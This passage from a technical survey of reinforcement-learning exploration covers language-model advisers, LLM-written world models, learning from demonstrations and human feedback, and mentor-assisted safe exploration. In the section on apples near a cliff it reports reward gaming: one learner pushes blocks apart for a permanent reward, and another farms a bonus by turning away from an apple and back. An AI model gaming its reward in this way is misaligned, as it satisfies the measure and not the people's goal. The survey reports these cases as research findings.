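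Part of the noise in GPT-4's answers came from what the camera showed. Sancaktar and colleagues also tried using two camera angles and keeping only the 70 per cent of pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same answer for both. The learner then used the drawer more, because the second camera showed it better, and handled the ball and blocks less than it did with one camera and all the pairs.

The first dataset also matters, because GPT-4 can only compare situations that some learner has already reached. Plan2Explore's stretching sometimes pushed the cabinet or knocked a block off the table. Even with the accurate adviser, a learner trained on scores from this dataset concentrated on the cabinet and that block. When the images came from a learner that could read the objects' positions, and so had handled them in more complex ways, the advised learner interacted more with the ball, the other block and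 the drawer. The advice reinforces whatever the first learner discovered. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest having GPT-4 judge new images from the advised learner's exploration and repeating the process, but did not test this.

### Suggesting the next move

A language model can also recommend an action directly. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) tests this with PPO, so the learner has no world model. Every five or ten steps, Llama 3 70B receives a map drawn in text characters, the mission and the last five actions, and outputs a move. The learner receives this hint as part of its observation, along with a flag showing whether a hint is available.

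Jain and Grossmann checked 30 hints by hand. The hint matched the best action in 73 per cent of cases, and the language model had read the map correctly in 76 per cent. With so few hints, the true share that match the best action could be anywhere from about 56 to 86 per cent. They then trained learners on three tasks from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written missions. The table gives the final success rates with a hint every five steps.

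| Task | No hints | Language-model hints | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Go to a given door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The learner sped up most in the easiest task, where it reached 50 per cent success nine times faster, after 120,000 steps instead of 1.08 million. In the door task it was only 1.2 times faster. In the hardest task, the success rate was 18.9 per cent with a hint every ten steps, but the hints partly conveyed the mission, which the standard learner could not read. When both learners could read the mission, the success rate was 20.4 per cent with hints and 15.9 per cent without.

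The learner can learn to reject bad hints only through ordinary training, which makes it less likely to follow hints in situations where following them tends to lead to failure. Hints aren't labelled as good or bad, so the learner has to recognise these situations from its own observations. Jain and Grossmann did not measure how often it followed good hints and rejected bad ones, but the door task suggests that it didn't learn to separate them well, since perfect hints helped a great deal and the language model's hints hardly helped at all.

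Hints that named a subgoal, such as going next to an object, did not seem to help even when they were perfect. Toro Icarte and colleagues' learner could use such advice because it had a distance function that showed which moves led towards the key. A learner with neither a model nor such a function has to discover which moves lead to a subgoal.

### Letting a language model write the world model

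A language model can leave the learner less to find out by describing how the environment works, instead of suggesting where to explore. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the world model as a computer program. Their method, Pinductor, is for environments that the learner can see only in part. In the grid tasks, the learner sees a three-by-three patch of squares.

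The language model receives a description of the task, a list of what a state contains (such as the grid, the learner's position and any object it carries) and ten recorded episodes, some of which failed. It writes a program that specifies how episodes start, what actions do, what the learner sees and what earns a reward.

To test a program, Pinductor makes ten guesses about the hidden state, runs each through the program with the recorded actions, and compares the predicted view with the recorded one. A guess at distance *d* from the recorded view gets the weight exp(−*d*/0.2). An exact match therefore has a weight of 1, and a guess that is wrong only about which way the learner is facing has *d* = 1 and a weight of about 0.007. The program's score depends on how well the surviving guesses predict the whole recording. The language model then revises the code using a list of the program's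 failures and of actions on which earlier versions disagreed. A planner uses the resulting program to choose the learner's moves, and the revision continues after each real episode.

The table gives the percentage of episodes won. Pinductor's figures cover its first three real episodes across ten runs. DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model, and PPO had 1,000 episodes. "One draft" means the planner used the language model's first program without revision.

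| Task | One draft | Pinductor | DreamerV3 with the recordings | DreamerV3 from scratch | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 14 | 83 | 97 | 100 | 67 |
| Lava | 8 | 83 | 39 | 0 | 15 |
| Unlock | 11 | 53 | 87 | 0 | 40 |
| Four rooms | 5 | 80 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| Block | 49 | 60 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

Pinductor was thus competitive with learners that had over 300 times as many real episodes. But it also had a description of the task, which DreamerV3 and PPO did not. Without the description, its average reward fell from 0.594 to zero in the lava task and from 0.433 to 0.130 in the four rooms task.

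Six and colleagues conclude from the first drafts' poor results that the language model supplies a candidate program and the data determine the final one. The four-rooms results complicate this conclusion. In that task, 40 of 49 first drafts already had the rules for movement, vision and reward exactly right, yet first drafts won only 5 per cent of episodes, while correct hand-written programs won 80 per cent with the same planner. Revision must have improved something else, perhaps the program's assumption about where the learner and the goal start.

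### The move that nobody had tried

In the Block task, a gripper moves along a row of three columns and has to stack six blocks in order. If it tries to move past the end of the row, it stays where it is. The recorded episodes came from a solver that never made this move in 780 steps. They fit equally well with a world in which the gripper reappears at the other end, so exploration is still needed to find out what the move does.

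In two of the ten runs, Pinductor began with a program that contained this mistake and kept it for all three episodes. In three others, the first program was correct, but a later revision introduced the mistake, and only one of these runs recovered. The learner received no reward in any of the eleven episodes with a wrong program, but solved 95 per cent of the episodes with a correct one. The mistake created a false shortcut, which the planner kept choosing. In episodes with a wrong program, 38 per cent of the moves changed nothing, compared with 6 per cent in the other episodes.

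R-MAX would treat a move past the end as unknown until it had tried it. A program predicts the result of every move without showing whether the prediction comes from data or a guess. Pinductor records where its candidate programs disagree, but uses this only to prompt the language model. The learner could instead try those moves, though this would help only if the revision took account of the results. Pinductor draws its final program at random from those with nearly the best scores, so it may still choose a wrong program that fits the data only slightly worse.

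Other mistakes have little effect on reward. In the lava task, half of the final programs contained an error. Most often, the error was to treat lava as impassable, when entering it actually ends the episode without a reward. The best plan avoids lava either way, and learners using the faulty programs earned nearly as much reward as those using correct ones. The learner doesn't need to explore to correct such an error, because no good plan depends on it.

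### When the code is there to read

A simulator's rules already exist as source code. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave this code to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, running on GPT-6 Astra. Codex used it to write a policy, a program that picks each action, rather than a world model. Codex could also test and revise the policy. While acting, the policy received only the observations an ordinary learner would get.

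The policies beat the model-free learners on 15 of 16 tasks. The table gives the average number of steps each method took to reach a set score. "Never" means the method did not reach that score within 10 million steps.

| Task | Coding agent | Model-free learner | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 1,789 | never | 400,000 |
| Four rooms | 3,651 | never | 3,100,000 |
| Remembering a cue | 1,221 | never | never |
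| Landing a spacecraft | 20,316 | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 |
| Walking on two legs | 529,773 | 633,333 | 2,166,667 |

These small numbers include the final test of 100 episodes, so Codex explored even less than they suggest. In one coordination task, episodes last 25 steps and the average was exactly 2,500 steps, the length of the test alone, so Codex must have passed in all three runs without trying anything first. On six BabyAI tasks, it wrote policies without recordings or practice that succeeded in every test episode. The best ordinary learner averaged 65 per cent after training on 2,000 expert episodes per task.

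Reading the source code accounts for only part of this. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks, giving Codex only the task descriptions and the results of its own trials. Access to the code improved the score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five, including all the grid tasks, where both versions succeeded every time. In the four-rooms task, Codex averaged 28.4 moves with the code and 34.4 without it. The code specifies exactly one opening in each inner wall, so Codex could infer walls it had not seen.

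These tasks may also have been in Codex's training data, since most are public benchmarks. When Six and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in their grid tasks with uninformative ones, the language model's output still named the benchmark in 48 of 50 runs. The results are therefore weaker evidence about environments that no one has written about.

Access to the code mattered most where recorded experience was poor. In a simulated kitchen where the policy had to complete four chores, Codex worked only from recordings, few of which showed all four. Its policies completed all four chores in 92 per cent of episodes when Codex could read the code and in 3 per cent when it could not. The code specified when each chore counted as done, so Codex could tell which recorded movements belonged to which chore.

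Precise physical control still took a lot of trial and error. Codex needed about half a million steps for the walking task, nearly as many as the model-free learner, even though it could read every equation of the simulation. When it had only recordings to work from, its policies for robots that run and for robot hands scored well below the best learned policies.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the code may be unavailable or may not match the real environment, so they do not conclude that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The office robot from the previous section, for example, would still have to wait at the doors to learn how often anyone comes by.

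## Learning from human demonstrations and corrections

A person who can already do a task can teach it without describing it in rules, formulas or prompts. They can do the task while the learner records, or look at what the learner is about to do and tell it where it goes wrong. Nine minutes of the person's time were enough in one experiment, while another took 170 hours.

### A teacher's runs instead of exploration

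Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much a learner still has to explore after seeing someone do the task. They were working on an autonomous helicopter, which a learner such as R-MAX would steer into every untried manoeuvre, including those that end in a crash. People can explore too boldly as well, and their helicopter first crashed when a human pilot tested its limits by moving the sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

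Their algorithm works like this:

1. A teacher does the task a number of times. The learner records every state and action and works out the teacher's average reward.
2. The learner fits a model to all the data it has so far.
3. It computes the best policy for that model.
4. It tries this policy several times in the real world and keeps the data.
5. If the policy earns nearly as much as the teacher did, the learner stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

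The learner never takes an action just to find out what it does. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, it still ends up with a policy nearly as good as the teacher's. It needs a number of rounds polynomial in the number of states and actions, the length of an episode, the maximum reward and the required precision. They prove a similar result for continuous systems whose next state is a linear function of the controls and of known features of the current state, plus noise.

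The proof uses a limit on how wrong a model can be about a policy. Suppose the model's probabilities are within ε of the truth for some set of state-action pairs, and the policy leaves this set in at most a fraction η of episodes. If an episode has *H* steps and no reward exceeds *R*max, the policy's real value *U* and its value in the model *Û* satisfy

$$|U(\pi)-\hat U(\pi)|\le H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}+\eta H R_{\max}$$

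With *H* = 50, ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the model is wrong by at most 0.75 *R*max, out of a possible total of 50 *R*max. It can be wrong by any amount about pairs outside the set.

After enough runs by the teacher, the model is accurate for the state-action pairs the teacher often visits, so it can accurately estimate the value of the teacher's policy. The learner could have chosen that policy, so the one it chose instead must have an estimated value at least as high. If the chosen policy then does badly in the real test, the model overestimated its value, which means the policy often reaches pairs for which the model is inaccurate. The test supplies data on those pairs, and only a limited number need correcting.

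Unlike R-MAX, which needs a model whose large errors are all overestimates, this learner needs a model that is accurate for one good policy. If the model overestimates another policy, the learner tries that policy and discovers the error. It may never discover an underestimate, but it can still follow the teacher's policy. In the grid, a teacher who demonstrates only the 20-move route over the nails, which has a value of 954, may therefore leave the learner using that route, with no reason to look for the detour, which has a value of 971.

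The learner can also do better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher makes two runs, hitting nails only on the way to the key in the first and only between the key and the door in the second. A model learned from both runs includes the clean half of each, and the best policy joins those halves. Abbeel and Ng note that even bad demonstrations are enough if together they cover the good parts of the state space.

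Taken literally, the guarantee is as impractical as the one for R-MAX. For a room with 200 states and four moves, episodes of 50 moves and an error of one per cent of the maximum total reward, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires more than 10^20 runs by the teacher. The guarantee also limits how many tests fall short but not by how much, and the first bad test may destroy a helicopter. The argument for safety rests on experience, since none of the many dozens of reward-seeking policies they had flown had deliberately jerked the helicopter about as the pilot did.

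### Calling the teacher only when necessary

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison point out in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* that, in an ordinary grid, a learner that never explores may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of state-action pairs, although a learner like R-MAX could learn without any. Demonstrations help more when exploring alone is impractical. A lock with 30 switches has about a billion settings, but a teacher can show the right one in a single demonstration.

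The learner uses a model that can return "unknown" instead of a prediction. Where it does, the learner assumes the maximum reward and explores, as R-MAX does. Where learning the outcome would take too long, the model makes a prediction anyway, often a pessimistic one. For example, it may predict that a lock won't open, and the learner then avoids the lock until the teacher corrects the prediction.

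Before each episode, the learner reports the total reward it expects, *U*A. The teacher knows the value *V*T of its own policy and does a run only if

$$U_A < V_T-\frac{k-1}{k}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the shortfall the teacher tolerates, and the learner's model must be accurate enough to estimate the values of policies to within ε/*k*, with *k* at least 2. Suppose the teacher's route is worth 971, ε is 20 and *k* is 2, which puts the threshold at 961. A learner that expects 954 gets a demonstration, but one that expects 990 because its model wrongly includes a gap in the wall does not. The second learner will do worse than the teacher in this episode, but it will discover that the gap doesn't exist.

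The teacher thus responds to the learner's low expectations rather than to its poor results. Walsh and colleagues show why with an action that works if any one of several conditions holds. Their learner assumes the action will work and learns only from failures. A teacher who stepped in after every failure would show the learner successes, which teach it nothing.

The number of runs the teacher must give depends on how many of the model's mistakes make it undervalue a policy. Anything the learner can find out for itself doesn't add to this number, and the time the learner spends doing worse than the teacher is still polynomial. The learner chooses a policy whose predicted return is at least as high as the model's prediction for the teacher's policy. If that predicted return is lower than the teacher's actual return, the model must be undervaluing the teacher's policy, so with high probability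 the teacher's run will pass through something the model has wrong.

Walsh and colleagues tested this with programs as teachers. In a block-stacking task, the learner had to learn which conditions each action requires and how often the action works when they are met. A learner that only explored spent its time trying combinations of conditions, while one that relied on the teacher kept receiving demonstrations for several episodes. In 28 of 30 trials, a learner that did both needed one demonstration to learn the conditions and worked out the probabilities by itself.

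In the second test, the teacher was expert at hunting a monster but ignored the berries, which were also worth points. The combined learner found the berries first. Its expected score then fell, because it estimated that it could earn points only from berries, and this drop prompted the teacher to show it how to hunt. It eventually did both and earned more than the learner that relied on the teacher and rarely picked berries.

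### Nine minutes with a game controller

Neural world models lack such guarantees, but demonstrations can help them in the same way, as data for the model. In *Agent-Centric Human Demonstrations Train World Models*, Staley, Goel and colleagues (2024) added demonstrations to DreamerV3. The person sees the same 64×64-pixel image as the learner and steers with a game controller for 1,000 steps, which takes two to three minutes. DreamerV3 then acts and trains for 1,000 steps, and the two alternate until the person has contributed 3,000 or 6,000 actions.

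DreamerV3 trains its policy inside the world model, in imagined runs that start from recorded states. In these runs, the policy chooses its own actions instead of copying the person's. The demonstrations add starting states along the whole path to the reward. They also contain the reward itself, and Whitehead pointed out that a learned model is useless without it.

In one task, PinPad5, the learner has to step on five coloured pads in the right order and gets no reward before the fifth. In the other, it searches a maze for coloured objects and has to remember where they are. The table gives the average number of steps to reach a share of the maximum reward. For the maze, the maximum is the best score any learner reached in the experiment.

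| Task and share of the maximum | With demonstrations | DreamerV3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Five pads, 50% | 60,463 | 400,350 |
| Five pads, 90% | 109,519 | never |
| Maze, 50% | 48,887 | 203,759 |
| Maze, 90% | 67,405 | 269,395 |

The first row is a rough comparison, because seven of the ten DreamerV3 runs without demonstrations failed to reach half the maximum within 400,000 steps. Every run with demonstrations reached that level. On an ordinary desktop computer, the demonstrations saved about seven hours of training on the pads. Three minutes of demonstrations helped a great deal, nine minutes made the results more consistent, and eighteen minutes were no better than nine.

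Direct imitation with the same data never earned a reward in either task. The network was trained to copy 6,000 of the person's actions and predicted 65 per cent of them correctly, but one wrong pad is enough to spoil the sequence, and the network had no way to learn how to recover from a mistake.

Staley and colleagues argue that the method should tolerate clumsy demonstrations, because the alternative early in training is data from a nearly random policy. The argument is plausible, but they gave all the demonstrations themselves and were experts at both tasks.

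### Old data from other tasks

Laboratories often have recordings made for other purposes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (Zhao, Scannell and colleagues, 2025) uses 60,000 such recordings, which total about 10 million steps, cover six simulated robot bodies and include no rewards. The recordings came from other learning programs rather than people. Some of these programs used curiosity-driven exploration, and others attempted tasks with noise added to their actions. Zhao and colleagues compare the mixture to the data people produce when they control a robot remotely and sometimes fail.

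The obvious first step is to train a world model on data from old runs before the task begins. This worked when the old runs were varied, but it hardly helped on many tasks. The new learner performs poorly at first and stays in a small region, often one that the old data barely cover. The model then trains only on that region and loses what it learned about the rest, and the imagined runs all start there too.

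Zhao and colleagues therefore keep using the old data during the task. The learner retrieves the old runs whose first images look most like those of its own runs. It keeps training the model on these runs and uses their states as starting points for imagined practice. It also trains a second policy to imitate them. In some episodes, this second policy takes over at a random moment and acts for a while before the main policy resumes.

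The second policy changes exploration by taking the learner to places it would not have reached alone, after which the learner continues with its own policy. The model has already been trained on old data from these places, so the advice has the opposite effect to curiosity, which would send the learner somewhere unfamiliar. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the second policy with a bonus for uncertainty, the learner did much worse on two hard robot-arm tasks.

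They tested the method on 72 simulated tasks of walking and handling objects, with 150,000 new steps for each. The total score was almost twice that of DreamerV3 and another standard learner that started from nothing. To catch up, those learners needed 500,000 steps per walking task and a million per handling task, or 61 million steps in total, compared with 10.8 million for the method. Counting the 10 million old steps as well reduces the saving from nearly sixfold to about threefold. The old data came from the same simulators and, for the robot arm, from the same 50 tasks, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work with recordings from elsewhere.

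### Judging what the learner imagines

Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so their demonstrations rarely show a learner what to avoid. The learner could find out by making the mistakes itself, such as driving off the road, perhaps with a person ready to veto its worst actions. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) simulates such mistakes instead and asks a person to judge them. Its method, ReQueST, first trains a world model on existing data. It then generates short runs with that model, asks the person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains a reward model on the labels. When the person is satisfied, the learner plans with both models and acts in the real world for the first time.

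The method invents four kinds of runs:

- runs on which several reward models disagree, because an answer will settle something
- runs with the highest predicted reward, to expose anything the reward model wrongly likes
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
- runs unlike any the person has labelled.

If *J*(τ) measures how well a run τ serves one of these purposes and *p*(τ) is its probability under the world model, the method looks for the run that maximises

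$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

A large λ keeps the runs realistic. A small one allows runs that could never happen, which may still teach the reward model something.

In one test, Reddy and colleagues used a flat square with a goal and a trap. During training, the learner always started in the corner far from the trap, so learners that received labels only for their real runs never learned it was there. When the start was moved next to the trap, these learners failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST had classified the whole trap as unsafe without ever visiting it, and never fell in. Labels on imagined runs also corrected an error in its reward model. After a few early demonstrations, the model gave high scores to moving up and to the right, even beyond the goal. The highest-scoring imagined runs therefore went straight to the top-right corner, and the user corrected the error by labelling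 them neutral there.

The "user" was a program that knew the right answers, so the experiment did not measure human effort or error. Reddy and colleagues had also written the square's rules of movement by hand, so errors in a learned world model could not affect the results. In a car-racing game with a learned model, the search produced incomprehensible runs even with a large λ. They had to start each run from a real recorded image and keep it close to the model's predictions. With those changes, ReQueST still beat learners that received feedback only on real driving. In the flat square, however, feedback on imagined runs was better than feedback on real ones only when the learner's start was moved from its usual corner.

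### Apples near a cliff

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with real people. The learner sees a simulated platform in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge.

To supply data for the world model, 20 contractors spent eight hours each wandering around the platform and trying not to fall. Another contractor then judged short, blurry clips generated by the model, drawing a curve with the mouse to show how well things were going at each moment. The curve rose as an apple came closer and dropped to the bottom near the edge. The first 500 clips showed random movement and took eight hours to judge. The next 200 showed behavior that the reward model scored highest or lowest, and took two hours. Judging took 10 of the 170 hours of human time, and collecting data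 for the world model took the rest.

After training, ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. A standard model-free learner ate all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST cut the number of falls by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the platform, and nearly all the remaining falls were by contractors collecting data. In a second version of the task, the distance between two blocks determined the reward signal. The standard learner pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and ignored the apples, while ReQueST kept eating apples because its reward came from the drawn curves.

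The person judges a film made by the model, so errors in the film can mislead them. If a hole looks like bare floor, the person will approve of walking over it. Rahtz and colleagues give some evidence on when this matters. They removed every run with a fall from the data and repeated the whole procedure, including the human judgements. The learner was about as safe as before. The contractor could see the edge coming and marked the approach as bad, so the model's prediction of the fall itself didn't matter.

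This works only when a person can see the danger before any harm occurs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens. A person also can't mark a danger that the video doesn't show.

The learner did collect fewer apples because of the model's errors. In the imagined clips, apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips could degrade into a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to draw a zero when they couldn't tell what was happening, and to treat a half-visible apple as if it weren't there. The reward model learned from these answers and sometimes failed to respond to an apple in plain view. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the poor image quality was the main cause, but can't rule out that people find it hard to draw consistent curves. More data would probably have improved the clips somewhat,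 since the contractors supplied only about 15,000 runs, and in a separate test with random movements the model kept improving up to about 100,000. But even the model trained on that many runs still showed these visual faults to some extent, so Rahtz and colleagues suspect that its design was the main limit.

Some failures came from the reward rather than the model. Because the curves reward closeness, a learner that followed them exactly would stop beside an apple and stay there, like the one that hovered next to the chest. Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus for when an apple disappears at close range. The learner sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and turning back.

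Ideally, a person would watch the learner in the model until they trusted it, and only then let it act in the actual environment. These models weren't good enough for that. Rahtz and colleagues chose the settings of their reward model by how well the learner did in the actual environment, and they acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible where a fall would have real consequences.

### Taking over inside the model

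A person can also correct imagined behaviour by showing what to do instead. In *Hi-WM*, Li, Zhou and colleagues do this for robots that already have a general policy but need to become reliable at a particular job. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls this stage post-training. The world model is used only for practice, and the robot's policy doesn't plan with it.

The policy runs inside the model while a person watches. When the imagined robot is about to fail, the person takes control for a few actions to correct it. The system saves states along the way, so the person can return to the same moment and try a different correction. The policy then trains on all the corrections. On a physical robot, each attempt would take up robot time, and someone would have to put the objects back.

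On three real tasks, with rigid and soft objects, the corrected policies succeeded 37.9 percentage points more often than the original ones. They also did 19.0 points better than a method that used the model in closed loop in a different way, so perhaps half of the gain comes from having a model to practise in.

Li and colleagues respond to the objection that the model may be wrong by reporting a correlation of 0.953 between policies' performance in the model and in reality. This is good evidence that the model can be used to tell better policies from worse ones, but weaker evidence about any single correction. If three policies succeed 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time in reality and 50, 70 and 90 per cent in the model, the correlation is perfect, but the person making corrections doesn't see the failures that would occur in a fifth of real attempts. The gains on real robots are more convincing,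 because correcting problems that exist only in the model would not have produced them.

It is hard for a world model trained mostly on successful robot demonstrations to imagine failures accurately. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tries to improve these predictions by training a world model on first-person recordings of people handling objects, and then on deliberately disturbed robot actions. The second stage has no real videos of the results, so it rewards predictions that match the action and look physically plausible. That should remove cups that float or melt, but a cup slipping to the left looks just as plausible as one slipping to the right, and the person will correct whichever one the model shows, even if the real cup would slip the other way.

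## Asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

Most of the learners in the previous section could start a new episode after a bad one. A surgical robot or a spacecraft may get only one attempt, so it has to behave well while it is still learning. Warnings like those Toro Icarte and colleagues used would only postpone its worst mistakes. But if a mentor can take over when asked, the learner can find out which actions are safe without trying the unsafe ones. It needs a rule for when to ask, because a learner that asks at every step never becomes useful on its own.

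### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 on every later step, the other leads to a state with a reward of 0, and the learner can never leave either state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

No algorithm can tell the two actions apart. Suppose the learner picks the first action with probability *p* and then has 1,000 steps left. On average, it loses 1,000(1 − *p*) if the first action is the good one and 1,000*p* if the second is. Whatever *p* is, at least one of these losses is 500 or more, and doubling the number of steps doubles that loss. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example and concludes that every algorithm has regret proportional to time in at least one of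 the two worlds.

Theorists usually assume that mistakes can be undone. Brafman and Tennenholtz, for example, intended R-MAX mainly for worlds without traps. Others return the learner to the start after every episode. One can also compare the learner with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, a learner in Hell has no regret, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to meet this standard in a broad enough range of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter.

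### Why trying everything ends badly

A learner is asymptotically optimal if, over time, the value of its policy approaches the best value obtainable from its present position. Even a learner in a trap can meet this requirement. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a learner with this guarantee in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a program can calculate) will, under one assumption about its actual environment, end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. "Incapacitated" means that the learner no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself, which for an agent in the real world would be a huge loss of ability.

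To see why, suppose the learner has tried a sequence of actions ten times without much benefit. A second world could behave identically up to that point but give the maximum reward forever after the eleventh try. If the learner never makes an eleventh try, it cannot tell the two worlds apart, so in the second world it would stay below the best possible value forever, which contradicts its guarantee. It therefore has to try again, and the same argument applies after any number of tries. As long as the opportunities keep coming, the learner must try every sequence of actions infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. If a sequence has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the learner on each try, the chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7 per cent.

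The theorem assumes that nothing the learner can do brings near-maximum reward forever. A learner that had found such a Heaven could stop exploring. It also applies only to learners that treat every computable world as possible. A learner that already knows it is on a grid with a key and some nails can rule out a world in which the eleventh nail brings endless reward.

A learner can also give up on asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring when the risk outweighs the likely benefit. One of the three authors made a similar choice as a child, when he thought he might be able to fly if he jumped off something high enough. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life.

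### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

The same paper presents Mentee, a learner that never explores by itself. It keeps a probability for each possible world and for each policy the mentor might have. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

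Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal learners, and it handed control to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps. Beating the mentor is more impressive than beating the other learners, because they had nobody to keep them away from the traps.

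Mentee is not safe, despite its guarantee. When the mentor is not in control, Mentee does whatever looks best on average under its current beliefs, and a mistaken belief can lead it into a trap.

### Delegating actions that may be unsafe

Kosoy's learner checks each action before it takes it. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes a possible world and how the mentor would act there. The number of states is finite too. The mentor has to meet two conditions:

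- The mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- In every state, the mentor has at least a small probability ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

These conditions allow a mentor who is far from the best. Where every action is safe, someone who chooses at random will do. The first condition also gives the learner a test of safety, because any action the mentor might take in a state must be safe there. The algorithm works like this:

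1. Start with equal belief in every hypothesis.
2. At the beginning of each interval of fixed length, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs, and plan to follow its best policy.
3. Before each action, go through all the remaining hypotheses. If the mentor might take the action under every one of them, take it. If there is even one under which the mentor never would, delegate, which means letting the mentor act instead.
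4. Update the beliefs from the mentor's action, if there was one, and from the new state. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the learner discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the test, and it delegates to the mentor when none does.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner considers two hypotheses. Suppose it draws the one in which the first action is good. Under the other hypothesis, the mentor would never take that action, so the learner delegates to the mentor. The mentor takes the first action, which eliminates the other hypothesis, and the learner needs no more help.

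The learner eventually stops asking for help, because it learns something each time it asks. It asks the mentor to act only when the hypotheses it still considers reasonably likely make different predictions about what the mentor might do, so the mentor's choice is always evidence against some of them. With eight equally likely hypotheses, the learner starts with three bits of uncertainty. If each question removes at least a tenth of a bit on average, the learner will ask at most 30 questions on average.

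Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, not against the mentor. The bounds depend on the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter. Regret grows at most in proportion to the horizon to the power of 3/4. With high probability, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to the horizon to the power of 1/4. As the horizon grows, both bounds shrink towards zero as a fraction of it. For example, when the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the regret bound rises eightfold and the question bound doubles.

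The regret bound is informative only for very long horizons. For ten hypotheses, four actions and a mentor with ε = 0.1, the bound is below the worst possible loss only when the horizon exceeds about 30 million steps, ignoring an unspecified constant. The learner may do much better than the bound, as it does in Heaven or Hell, where it needs to ask only one question.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out a fatal mistake. The learner can take calculated risks because it discards unlikely hypotheses. Otherwise, a single far-fetched danger could keep it asking the mentor indefinitely. But it may discard the true hypothesis, and an unsafe action could then pass the safety test. The probability of this is at most η times the number of other hypotheses, or 0.9 per cent with ten hypotheses in total and η = 0.001.

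### Planning for the worst plausible world

A finite list of hypotheses may not include the real world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list that can cover every world a program could simulate, including worlds whose behaviour depends on everything that has happened so far. With such a list, the learner cannot wait until it has ruled out every danger, because some hypothesis always makes the next step fatal. Instead, it takes the most probable worlds, in order, until together they account for more than a share β of its belief. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

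$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

where $\mathcal M^{\beta}$ is the set of worlds it has kept and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the value of policy π in world ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the learner can take a shortcut or the long way, and considers three worlds possible, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third, where the floor collapses. The long way is worth 0.4 in all three. A learner that maximises its average value takes the shortcut, which is worth 0.78 on average. A pessimistic learner with β = 0.85 also takes the shortcut, because the first two worlds cover 0.9 of its belief and the shortcut's worst case in them is 0.8. With β = 0.95 it must include the third world, which lowers the shortcut's worst case to 0, so it takes the long way.

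This pessimism would stop the learner from ever trying the shortcut, so it needs a mentor to try it. To decide whether to ask, the learner samples one world and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that policy would get in that world. It asks if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its best worst-case value is 0.

In the example with β = 0.95, suppose the learner is sure that the mentor would take the shortcut, and draws the margin uniformly between 0 and 2. If it draws the first world, the mentor's policy is ahead by 0.5, so the learner asks with probability 0.25. In the second world the lead is 0.4, so it asks with probability 0.2, and in the third there is no lead, so it doesn't ask. Altogether, the learner asks with probability 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.21. If the mentor then crosses the floor and it holds, the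 learner rules out the third world and can take the shortcut itself from then on.

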